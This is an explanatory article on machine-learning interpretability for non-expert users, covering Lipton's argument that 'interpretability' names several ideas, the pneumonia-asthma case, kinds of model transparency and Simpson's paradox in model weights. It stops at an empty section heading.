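# Interpretability and Trust in Machine-Learning Models Used by Non-Experts

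## Models, non-expert users and the demand for explanations

A machine-learning model is a procedure that turns information about a case into an output, such as a prediction, a category or a passage of text. A computer derives the procedure from examples, rather than a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such models to estimate whether borrowers will repay, hospitals to identify patients at risk, and some courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the people who act on these outputs, or are affected by them, have no training in machine learning.

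Since about 2015, researchers, companies and legislators have tried to help non-experts by supplying explanations along with models' outputs. Their goal is interpretability, or explainability, which roughly means that a person can understand a model or its outputs. This definition is loose because people use the terms loosely. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) argued that "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas. Many researchers also claim that interpretability is what allows people to trust a model.

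### Learning from examples

A lender that wants to predict defaults might start with its records of past loans. Each record holds features, which are measured properties such as the borrower's age or number of late payments, and a label, either "repaid" or "defaulted". A program adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a classifier, a model that assigns each new case to one of the known categories.

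A flexible enough model can reproduce old records by fitting their random quirks, so matching them is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. Developers therefore split the records at random, fit the model to one part (the training data) and test it on the rest (the test data). A model that does much worse on the test data has failed to find a pattern that carries over to new cases. The most common measure of success is accuracy, the share of cases that the model gets right. A classifier that sorts 900 of 1,000 test loans correctly has an accuracy of 90 percent. But if only 100 of those borrowers defaulted, a rule that predicts repayment for everybody would be just as accurate. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define accuracy and stress that it leaves out how and why a model reaches its predictions.

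Another weakness of test data is that they come from the same source as the training data. Lipton describes a model that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the records, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthmatic patients would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. Randomly splitting the records into training and test data would not have exposed the problem, because both sets would have contained the same pattern.

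Clustering uses only the features, without labels, to divide cases into groups whose members resemble one another. A lender might find that it has one group of young customers with several small loans and another of older homeowners with a single large loan. Nobody has recorded the correct group for each customer, so the lender cannot compute accuracy in the sense above. The same customers may also be grouped differently if the analyst picks other features or asks for five groups instead of three.

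### Linear models, decision trees and neural networks

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds up the results. A positive weight raises the output and a negative one lowers it. In a credit model, for example, a late payment adds the same amount whatever else is true of the borrower. Logistic regression computes the same kind of sum and converts it into a probability. Lipton reports that FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, trains its models by logistic regression on features such as debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts, and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice.

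A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Each question concerns one feature (is this patient's diastolic blood pressure over 150?), each answer determines which question comes next, and the last answer determines the output. During training, the program looks for the questions that best separate the labels. Because later questions can differ from branch to branch, a tree can treat a late payment as serious for one sort of borrower and trivial for another, which a linear model on the same features cannot do.

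A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, computes a weighted sum, applies a simple fixed function to it (one common function turns every negative number into zero) and passes the result on. The first layer receives the features and the last produces the output. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces the error. Every step is elementary arithmetic, but there may be billions of weights, and an individual weight need not correspond to anything people have a word for. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text. Neural networks are the standard example of a black box, a model whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow.

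### A running example

The following lender is invented, and its model is much simpler than any real one. The model uses two features. L equals 1 if the applicant has made a late payment recently and 0 otherwise; D equals 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. The risk of default, in percent, is

10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD

and the lender refuses anyone whose score is above 50. Only four scores are possible.

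| Recent late payment (L) | High debt (D) | Risk score | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 30 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | Refuse |

The applicant in the example has both a recent late payment and high debt, scores 70, and does not get the loan. The term 30LD adds 30 points to the features' separate contributions when both are present, and is zero otherwise. Without it, the applicant would score 40 and the lender would accept. This term makes the model non-linear in L and D. A decision tree with two questions and four endings gives the same scores. The cut-off at 50 turns the score into a classification with two categories.

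Anyone who has the formula can check the decision in a few seconds, but even this model is a black box to the applicant, who has only a letter of refusal.

### Who asks for an explanation

The developer who built the lender's model wants to find faults in it. Does the extra 30 points reflect a real pattern among borrowers, or did it come from a handful of odd records? *GFGE* (2026), *GFGE* (2026)

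, a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, gives the inspection of data quality and model structure as typical developers' concerns.

A professional in another field who uses the model, such as a loan officer or a doctor, has a decision to make and usually little time. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) discusses a clinician who receives an alert that a patient is at high risk. The clinician has deep medical training but limited familiarity with machine learning, and needs to understand the prediction well enough to decide whether to intervene. Such professionals can contribute knowledge that the model lacks. A loan officer may know that an applicant's late payment was the bank's mistake, and will want to know how much it affected the score.

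Members of the public also use models without going through a professional. Someone might enter their details in the lender's online calculator before applying, or ask a chatbot about a rash. They want to know whether they can rely on the answer, and perhaps what happens to the information they typed. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (2023), which compares research on explanation with the European Union's AI Act, lists bias, privacy and trust among the concerns of these "AI novices".

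The person a model makes a decision about may never see the model. A refused loan applicant wants to know why the lender said no, what would have to change for it to say yes, and whether there are grounds for a challenge. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of empirical studies, distinguishes the needs of affected people, who seek recourse or contest the output, from those of decision-makers, who need to make informed decisions with appropriate trust. Existing explanations rarely meet the needs of affected people, according to *Information That Matters* (2024), an empirical study that catalogued such people's questions. It also treats the intention behind a system as relevant information for them, and an account of the model's weights and features would not supply this.

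Everyone in this list except the developer is a non-expert user, or lay user, meaning someone with no training in machine learning. These users differ greatly in what they know. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) distinguishes knowledge of the technology from knowledge of the field where it is used. A doctor lacks only knowledge of the technology, while a patient may lack both.

Researchers have not always distinguished between these people. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) takes the case of an insurance company that uses a model to set prices, and places the staff who operate it, the company's director and the clients in a single "user community". This seems too coarse, since an employee can often overrule the output and a client cannot. *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) more usefully lists the data subject separately from the end user. The distinction matters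 because an explanation designed for one person can be useless to another. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* warns that a design centred on the clinician may exclude the patient. Regulators and auditors may also require formal documentation, which, as *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes, can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for.

### How the demand grew

The demand for explanations predates current machine-learning models. In the 1970s MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing blood infections, could display which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. Systems of that generation could show their reasoning step by step, but users often found these traces unhelpful, and the systems performed poorly on complex real cases. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) dates the abbreviation XAI, for explainable artificial intelligence,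 to 2004. The abbreviation became popular only after the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) adopted it.

By then neural networks had overtaken the older methods on many tasks, and their wider success made their opacity a practical problem. DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Gunning's slides for prospective contractors (2016, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*) paired the questions of a present-day user with what that user would be able to say if the programme succeeded. For example, "When can I trust you?" would become "I know when to trust you". Another slide showed neural networks as high in accuracy and low in explainability, and decision trees as the reverse. That chart has continued to circulate, although Gunning labelled it "notional" and it was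 not based on measurements.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes eleven teams that built explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. The intended users were people such as an intelligence analyst sifting a computer's recommendations or an operator sending out an autonomous vehicle. These professionals have a task, some training and repeated chances to see the system perform, all of which a refused borrower lacks.

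European law also increased the demand for explanations. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. Many readers took it to grant a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though lawyers dispute how far it does. Afroogh and colleagues credit the regulation with making explanation a compliance matter for companies, while DARPA's funding was making it a recognised research field. Public worry about racial bias in criminal sentencing and credit scoring probably added to the demand.

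Since then, far more lay people have begun to use models directly. OpenAI's report *How people are using ChatGPT* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million in 2025, and the company counted 1.2 billion by September 2026. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) points out that the count can include one person several times, for instance when somebody has two accounts. The number of individuals is therefore uncertain, but it must still be many hundreds of millions. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the same model generates more text, and this is now perhaps the most common kind of explanation lay people receive.

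### From explanation to trust

Much of this effort rests on the idea that an explanation helps a person understand the model, and that this understanding leads the person to trust it. In Gunning and Aha's careful version, the explanation contributes to the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works, which in turn contributes to trust that may be "appropriate, or inappropriate". DARPA wanted users to also know when to doubt the system. The looser version leaves out the possibility of inappropriate trust and treats more trust as the natural result of more explanation.

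Either step can fail. Suppose the invented lender tells the applicant that it refused the loan because of a recent late payment and high debt. This is true, but the applicant cannot tell from it that the lender accepts people who have only one of these problems. If the lender instead publishes the whole formula, the applicant can understand the model completely but still not know whether 70 out of 100 people with that score really default.

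## Lipton's argument that interpretability is several ideas

Lipton first made the argument in a 2015 KDnuggets blog post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, which he wrote as a doctoral student. The post challenged the common belief that logistic regression is interpretable and neural networks are not. Lipton pointed out that anyone can measure even an opaque model's accuracy, and that people who know the accuracy of two models may still call only one of them interpretable. Interpretability must therefore be something other than accuracy.

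One candidate is a plain sentence about the output, such as "you are likely to get diabetes because you eat a lot of sugar and have a high body mass index". For a logistic regression with a handful of features, the largest weights are enough to write such a sentence. If the model has a million features and the evidence is spread thinly across them, a sentence about the top three describes very little of what the model did. The weights can also mislead. If the developer adds blood glucose as a feature, training will shift weight to it from sugar intake, because blood glucose predicts diabetes better. A reader who looked only at the weight on sugar intake might then conclude that sugar hardly matters.

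Lipton turned these doubts into a general argument in the 2016 paper. He revised the paper in 2017 and published a reworded version in a computing magazine in 2018.

### The argument step by step

Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Researchers often claim that a model is interpretable without defining the word.
2. Either they all agree on a definition that nobody has written down, or the term is ill-defined.
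3. If they agreed on a definition, they would want interpretability for similar reasons and would count similar properties of a model as providing it.
4. In fact their reasons differ, and so do the properties.
5. So the term is ill-defined, and claims that a model is interpretable may have what Lipton calls a "quasi-scientific character".

Lipton does not state the third premise, but the argument depends on it. The phrase in the conclusion seems to mean that such claims look like technical results although nobody has specified what would make them false. The paper mainly covers supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves clustering aside.

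The second premise omits a third option, that a word can have several clear meanings. "Bank" has two, and nobody would call it ill-defined; a speaker just has to make clear which one is meant. Interpretability could be like that, and Lipton's conclusion that the word covers "several distinct ideas" fits this third option at least as well as the second. The third option is also more hopeful, because researchers can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend.

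### Why people ask for an interpretation

Before sorting out the meanings of interpretability, Lipton asks why anyone wants an interpretation. The usual scores for a classifier depend only on its predictions and the correct labels. Lipton infers that someone who has seen the score and still asks for an interpretation wants something from the model that the score does not measure. The demand comes from a mismatch between what developers train and test a model to do and what people need from it in use.

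The invented lender's test score, for instance, measures how well the model predicts which past borrowers defaulted. The lender also needs to obey discrimination law and needs the model to keep working if unemployment rises next year. Lipton's example is a hiring algorithm that should serve productivity, ethics and legality together. Productivity can perhaps go into a formula, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. Lipton adds in the 2018 version that if somebody could write one, developers could train the model to satisfy it and would regard the problem as solved.

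Trust is the best-known reason people want interpretability, and Lipton finds that the word "trust", like "interpretability", has several meanings. He lists four other motives.

Researchers sometimes want to learn about causes. A simple regression might show a strong association between the drug thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. Supervised learning finds associations, any of which could be due to an unrecorded factor. Researchers hope that reading the model will give them hypotheses to test by experiment.

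A second motive is transferability, meaning that the model should still work when conditions change. People apply skills in unfamiliar situations much better than models do. Researchers have made image classifiers fail by altering pictures so slightly that a person sees no difference. Borrowers can also manipulate their credit scores. Lipton notes that they can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending, which leaves them no better able to repay.

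Informativeness matters when a person makes the decision and the model only advises. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser just names a conference, the student cannot combine the adviser's knowledge with her own, even if the choice is good. A diagnostic model can be informative by showing the doctor similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

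The last motive is fairness. High accuracy gives little assurance that a court's predictions of reoffending, for example, do not discriminate by race, so people ask to see the reasons for them. European law also requires that people be able to contest automated decisions. Lipton found that research on interpretability had hardly addressed this requirement.

### The pneumonia model

Lipton's main example of failed transfer is the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the full history. In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions set out to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks predicted best as measured by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient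 who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is chance). On one set of records, the network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77; on another, the network led by about 0.02.

The team was also testing a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but anyone could read its rules, and one of them said that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took this rule to the doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics watch their breathing, seek help early, and get aggressive treatment, often in intensive care. But the researchers needed to know how much danger an asthmatic was in before anyone had decided on treatment, and they could not learn that from the records.

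Nobody had seen the rule inside the neural network, but the team inferred that the network must have learned it too, since it had trained on the same patients and was more accurate. They knew several ways to fix this, such as removing asthmatics from the training data, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else in it needed fixing. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy is protective and advised sending those women home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but through a single negative weight, which they could see and set to zero or make positive.

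About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a newer kind of model on it. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its form is much the same as that of the invented lender's formula, in which 30LD is the pair term. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and the researchers could plot every term. The plots showed the asthma pattern again. They also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. The researchers suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care.

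Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs should use the low figure for asthmatics, because asthmatics will in fact get fast treatment. The same figure is dangerous when used to decide whom to admit. Someone reading the model must therefore also know how the data arose and what the predictions are for.

This is good evidence that people who understand a model can find faults that testing its accuracy would not reveal. It is weaker evidence for giving explanations to non-experts, because researchers and doctors found the problem together, before anyone used the model on a patient, by reading a whole model and asking why a pattern existed. A lay person would probably find the asthma rule surprising, as the researchers did, but might not be able to tell whether it was a mistake or a discovery. Many people would overlook the chest-pain pattern because it is less obviously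 strange.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the proposed ways of making a model interpretable into two groups. Transparency concerns how the model works, and can apply to the whole model, its separate parts or its training procedure. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else a person can learn from a model after training. Examples include a sentence about the output, a picture highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and a list of similar cases. Lipton admits that the division is not absolute, since some post-hoc techniques are meant to reveal what a model's parameters do.

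Human beings can give post-hoc explanations without being transparent. A loan officer can say why she refused an application, but nobody can follow the workings of her brain, and the process that produced her decision may differ from the one that produced her account of it. If a bank replaced her with the invented lender's formula, the process would be completely transparent, but there would be no account of the decision unless somebody wrote one.

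Of the paper's four conclusions, the one that gained most attention is that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than neural networks. The training procedure for linear models is better understood. But a linear model with thousands of features is too large for a person to take in, and to match a network's accuracy it often needs heavily processed features that mean little to anyone. A network can often work from raw data, whose features people recognise, and it may offer more material for post-hoc explanation.

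Lipton also asks anyone who claims interpretability to say which kind they mean. Developers who claim transparency can show it directly. Those who offer post-hoc explanations should state the explanations' purpose and give evidence that they achieve it.

The remaining two conclusions are warnings. The first is that insisting on transparency can reduce accuracy. If developers give doctors a simpler model to win their confidence, and it predicts worse, patients may be worse off. The second is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers tune them to please their recipients. Lipton cites reports that American colleges have attributed admissions decisions to virtues such as "leadership" when the real reason was race or gender. A program trained to produce acceptable reasons could do the same on a much larger scale. The 2018 version adds that researchers had mostly avoided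 saying what makes an explanation correct, and sometimes just asked people which one they liked.

### What the critique does and does not attack

In the 2015 post, Lipton grants that the desire for interpretability is "often sincere and often justified". The objections in the later papers are to unqualified claims and to research that starts before anyone has stated the problem. According to Lipton, better algorithms and experiments cannot make up for a badly formulated question.

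Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, criticised both sides of the debate over interpretability. The title is a remark developers often make, meaning that a doctor will refuse a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation, so developers must supply interpretable models. Proponents started from this remark and produced algorithms, sometimes offering only an attractive picture as proof of interpretability. Detractors replied that it is unfair to demand interpretability from machines when human decisions are not interpretable either. Lipton finds this unconvincing because people can explain much of what they do, and the detractors themselves presumably still ask other people for reasons. Any speaker at the conference, for example, could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California.

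Lipton argues that both sides debate interpretability without defining it. A linear model is interpretable if the word means simple, but not if it means showing what in the world the predictions depend on. The answers are nearly the opposite for a human decision-maker, who is not simple but can give some account of what a decision depended on.

In the same essay, Lipton complains that researchers constantly invoke doctors and borrowers but seldom ask them what they want. Borrowers might insist, for example, that whoever judges their application know what a loan is and what it means to pay one off. Lipton argues that a supervised model has no such knowledge and that no interpretation technique could supply it. Developers who had asked first would know that they needed a different kind of system or a person to judge the applications.

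### Does the argument hold?

Lipton drew the first premise from reading the literature and gave no counts. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) have since examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Seventy-seven percent proposed a new method, but only 11 percent formally defined what the explanations were supposed to achieve, and 11 percent included a study with users. These figures are approximate because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88 percent of a sample of only 25. A paper without a formal definition may also have an adequate one in words. Even so, the habit Lipton described seems to have persisted, although researchers have cited Lipton for almost a decade.

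There is a little evidence that everyone agrees on an unwritten definition of interpretability. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), ten of fifteen researchers and practitioners took the word to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, instead describes interpretation as relating a model's output to the system's purpose and to the goals and values of its users, which a person might do without knowing the inner workings. Researchers in 2016 could complain that nobody had written a definition, but there are now many conflicting ones.

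The step from "ill-defined" to "quasi-scientific" is harder to defend. Biologists still disagree about what a species is, and doctors about what counts as health, but neither field is quasi-scientific. Science doesn't require a universal definition, because a biologist can choose a criterion for a particular study, such as whether two populations interbreed, and other biologists can check the result. Lipton came close to granting this in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), written with Jacob Steinhardt. They call "interpretability" a suitcase word, a term that packs several meanings together. They accept that such words can be useful as names for an aspiration, and that one overarching idea may unite the meanings, but they object to using such words in technical arguments.

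Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest why loose definitions may do more harm in explainability than elsewhere. Deep learning also advanced by trial and error, well ahead of its theory, but its researchers could see whether predictions were improving. Explainability researchers have no comparable measure. If two teams each announce a more interpretable model and neither has said what would count as more interpretable, nobody can tell whether either has made progress. The charge of quasi-science therefore seems fair for such comparisons, but not for a researcher who says exactly what a user should be able to do with an explanation and then tests it. Some researchers have tried to make testability part of the definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations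 of neural networks, as producing falsifiable explanations.

Other papers seek a single general definition of interpretability. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) agrees that the lack of a definition has left research ill-posed and proposes one, but concedes that checking directly whether a model meets it is intractable. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) also seeks a mathematical definition. It opposes the view, which it attributes to Murphy (2023), that there will never be a universal definition because interpretability depends on the user and the task.

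The weakest part of the argument is the inference from many motives to many concepts. People want money for different purposes, such as rent and holidays, but money is still one thing. The philosophers Beisbart and Räz make this comparison in *Philosophy of science at sea* (2022). They take interpretability to be, very roughly, the degree to which people understand a machine-learning model, and suggest that understanding may be an all-purpose means to the various ends on Lipton's list. They are replying to Krishnan, who in *Against Interpretability* (2020) went further than Lipton by proposing to discuss the ends directly wherever possible.

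The comparison with money answers the point about motives, but it is a weaker answer to Lipton's other evidence, that the same system can be interpretable in one sense and not in another. A defender of the single concept might say that health is also one concept, even though a person can have a sound heart and a bad knee. That is reasonable, but it accepts most of Lipton's argument. If understanding has several aspects, and a linear model does better on one and worse on another, the claim that linear models are more interpretable can't be settled until somebody names the aspect. Beisbart and Räz themselves allow that no unified picture may emerge.

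Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept that people use the word inconsistently and propose to fix this by separating explaining an output from making the explanation understandable. On their account, the input, all the weights and the rule that picks the most probable category together entail a neural network's output, and so already explain it. Adding a million weights makes this explanation harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. A person interprets an explanation by turning it into a more understandable one. In the lender's case, the formula with the applicant's values filled in would be the explanation, and "you have a recent late payment and high debt" would be the result of interpreting it.

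Beisbart and Räz object that this is a stipulation, since researchers who call for interpretability do not usually think they already have an explanation. They seem right about how people talk. The proposal is still useful because it shows that the refusal letter and the formula differ both in how easily the applicant can follow them and in content, since the letter leaves out the extra 30 points.

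## What it means for a model to be transparent

Lipton divides transparency, or understanding how a model works, into three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can take the features of a case and the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training, such as weights) and work through every calculation by hand, in reasonable time, to reach the output. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning a person can grasp. It is algorithmically transparent if we know how its training procedure behaves, for instance that it converges to one solution.

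The invented lender's formula, 10 + 20L + 10D + 30LD, can have all three. Anyone can calculate a score in seconds. Each number has a plain meaning. For example, a recent late payment adds 20 points for someone without high debt. Suppose the lender fitted the formula by least squares, a standard method that minimizes the sum of squared errors on past loans. Training then amounts to computing the default rate in each of the four groups of borrowers, which gives 10, 20, 30 and 70 percent. Only one set of numbers fits best, provided every group contains at least one borrower.

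### Why the three can come apart

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta et al., 2019) treats the three properties as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and every decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent.

Small changes to the lender's case cast doubt on this. Suppose the lender replaces L and D with two yes-or-no indicators from a data broker who keeps their meaning secret. An applicant with a 1 on both can still calculate a score of 70 but doesn't know what the indicators mean, so the model is simulatable but not decomposable. Or suppose a committee chose the numbers in the original formula by a method that nobody recorded. The arithmetic would be just as easy and the features just as clear, but the model would lack algorithmic transparency.

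A linear model with 5,000 plainly named features is decomposable, but nobody could work through its calculations in a reasonable time. If its features are also anonymous, the model has only algorithmic transparency, because least squares still has a single solution unless some features duplicate others.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can defend part of the nesting because they define algorithmic transparency differently, as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from input to output. A user who can do the whole calculation arguably has that ability, regardless of how the lender found the numbers. But the data broker's secret indicators are still a counterexample to the claim that every simulatable model is decomposable.

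Some researchers assign one property to each type of model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen methods on 216 datasets, lists linear models as primarily decomposable and decision trees as primarily simulatable. It labels nearest-neighbour models, which classify a case by looking up the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent. This scheme is convenient, but it gives a tree with four endings the same label as a tree with a million. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are more careful, and acknowledge that a tree loses simulatability and then decomposability as it grows.

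### Working through a model by hand

Whether a model is simulatable depends on how much time is reasonable for a person to work through its calculations. Lipton concedes that this is subjective, but argues that human capacity is so limited that reasonable estimates can differ by only a few orders of magnitude. Any sensible limit will exclude some models of every type.

The size of a model is also different from the length of one calculation. In a linear model, the calculation grows with the number of features, so 5,000 features mean 5,000 multiplications for each applicant. A decision tree with 20 levels of yes-or-no questions can have 2²⁰ endings, which is over a million, but each applicant passes through only 20 questions. A neural network with two features, three units in the middle and one output has 13 parameters, which makes it far smaller than the tree and easier to simulate than the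 large linear model. A person with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes.

Whether a person needs to see one path or the whole tree depends on what they want to know. A refused applicant who suspects a clerical error needs only the path through the 20 questions. Somebody looking for a fault like the asthma rule would have to read the whole tree, because that path doesn't show how the tree treats other people.

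Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested how well people can simulate small models. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried. Each person received a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with worksheets for the arithmetic of the last two. The features were letters, such as a and b, so participants were simulating models they could not have decomposed. After working out a model's yes-or-no output, they had to say what it would be if one feature changed slightly. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks for redoing it.

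| Model | Correct output | Correct after a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Participants' 54 percent accuracy on the network is statistically indistinguishable from the 50 percent that guessing would give. Doing the network's arithmetic apparently taught people little about how it would respond to a change. Some participants spent more than half an hour on a network. The researchers suggest that people may struggle with models that need more than about 100 operations, although only the networks in their study were that large. Even with a worksheet and at most five features, more than a third of people got the logistic regression wrong, so lay users may be unable to simulate a model that looks simulatable to its developer.

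Researchers also use "simulatability" in a weaker sense. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well a person can predict a model's outputs after receiving its explanations. The person does not have to work through any calculation.

People can sometimes predict a model's behavior without being told how it works. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without revealing the rule. After some practice with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected good predictions only when an algorithm followed a single familiar concept and applied it much as a person would. Accuracy was 85 percent for algorithms that met these conditions and 54 percent for the rest, where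 guessing would give 50 percent. The predictable algorithms included a large language model's rankings by writing quality, while the unpredictable ones included a ranking by the share of odd digits in a post's engagement counts, such as likes and views.

Complexity therefore does not always prevent people from predicting what a model will do. But this is weak evidence against simple models, because participants had to guess the odd-digit rule. If they had known it, they could have applied it almost perfectly.

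### What a weight means

Decomposability, the property that each part of the model makes sense by itself, may be less useful to a lay user than it looks, because the weight on one feature depends on which others the model includes. In the diabetes example, the weight on sugar intake shrank when the developer added blood glucose. A weight can even change sign. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. The following invented figures for 2,000 people show how a weight can change sign.

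| Group | Vaccinated | Of whom ill | Unvaccinated | Of whom ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 60 (30%) |
| Young | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 92 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people are ill less often in both age groups, but more often overall. This is because most vaccinated people are old, and old people are ill much more often whether or not they are vaccinated. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

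Let V equal 1 for a vaccinated person and 0 otherwise. A linear model with V as its only feature gives the risk of illness, in percent, as

9.2 + 7.2V

and the weight on vaccination is positive. If the developer adds a feature O, equal to 1 for an old person, and a term for the pair, the model becomes

4 − 2V + 26O − 8VO

which has the same form as the lender's formula. Vaccination now lowers the predicted risk by 2 points for the young and by 10 points for the old.

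Both models describe the data correctly. Someone who knows only that a person is vaccinated should put the risk at 16.4 percent, because that person is probably old. Reading 7.2 as the effect of the vaccine would be a mistake. A weight in a linear model is the difference in predicted output between two cases that differ in one feature and match on the other features in the model. To interpret it, a reader needs to know what the developer left out, which the formula does not show.

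Real data can easily have this pattern, because doctors give vaccines to the people who most need them. *Misleading Epidemiological and Statistical Evidence in the Presence of Simpson's Paradox* describes simulated patients with chronic lung disease, which was severe in 75 percent of the vaccinated and 25 percent of the unvaccinated. The vaccine looked useless overall, even though vaccinated patients had fewer respiratory infections at each level of severity.

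A feature can also receive a large weight when it has no relation to the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which one feature is a signal plus some noise and the other is the same noise alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the weights are 1 and −1. Statisticians call the second feature a suppressor variable. Similarly, someone can find the weight of the fruit in a crate by weighing the full crate and subtracting the weight of the empty one. The empty crate's weight is unrelated to the amount of fruit, but it is necessary for the calculation.

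According to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), such examples refute the widespread belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong, because the weights 1 and −1 describe exactly and simply what the model does with its inputs. The examples do show that it is a mistake to read weights as facts about the world, and a lay person given a list of weights is likely to read them that way.

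Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, mark this difference by using "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting that structure to existing knowledge of the subject. In their terms, 9.2 + 7.2V is perfectly interpretable, but explaining it requires some knowledge of who gets vaccinated.

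### Linear models and neural networks compared

Algorithmic transparency is the strongest basis for the claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model's squared error, plotted against its weights, forms a bowl with one lowest point, so training on the same data should always end at the same weights. A network's error has many dips, and two training runs that start from different random weights can produce different networks. Lipton adds that nobody can guarantee in advance that training a network will work on a new problem. Predictable training matters to a developer who has to retrain a model regularly without supervision, but it helps a lay user less, since least squares will produce the misleading 7.2 every time.

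A linear model is easier to simulate than a neural network with the same features, because a network with several hidden units needs more arithmetic. But a network with 13 parameters is easier to simulate than a linear model with thousands of features. Gambhir and colleagues take it as an axiom that machine-learning models differ from classical scientific ones only in size, and for simulatability this seems right. Most networks used in practice are enormous, so it is still a fair rule of thumb that linear models are easier to simulate.

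Decomposability is harder to judge. Lipton argues that linear models can lose it, partly from work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical records, in which linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by using heavily processed features. But this comparison covers only inputs, while Lipton's definition also includes parameters and calculations. A network that takes in a patient's raw blood pressure has an input any doctor understands, but it also has thousands of weights that usually correspond to nothing a doctor could name. Lipton's argument therefore shows that linear models can lose decomposability, but not that ordinary networks have it.

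### Do people who can simulate a model catch its mistakes?

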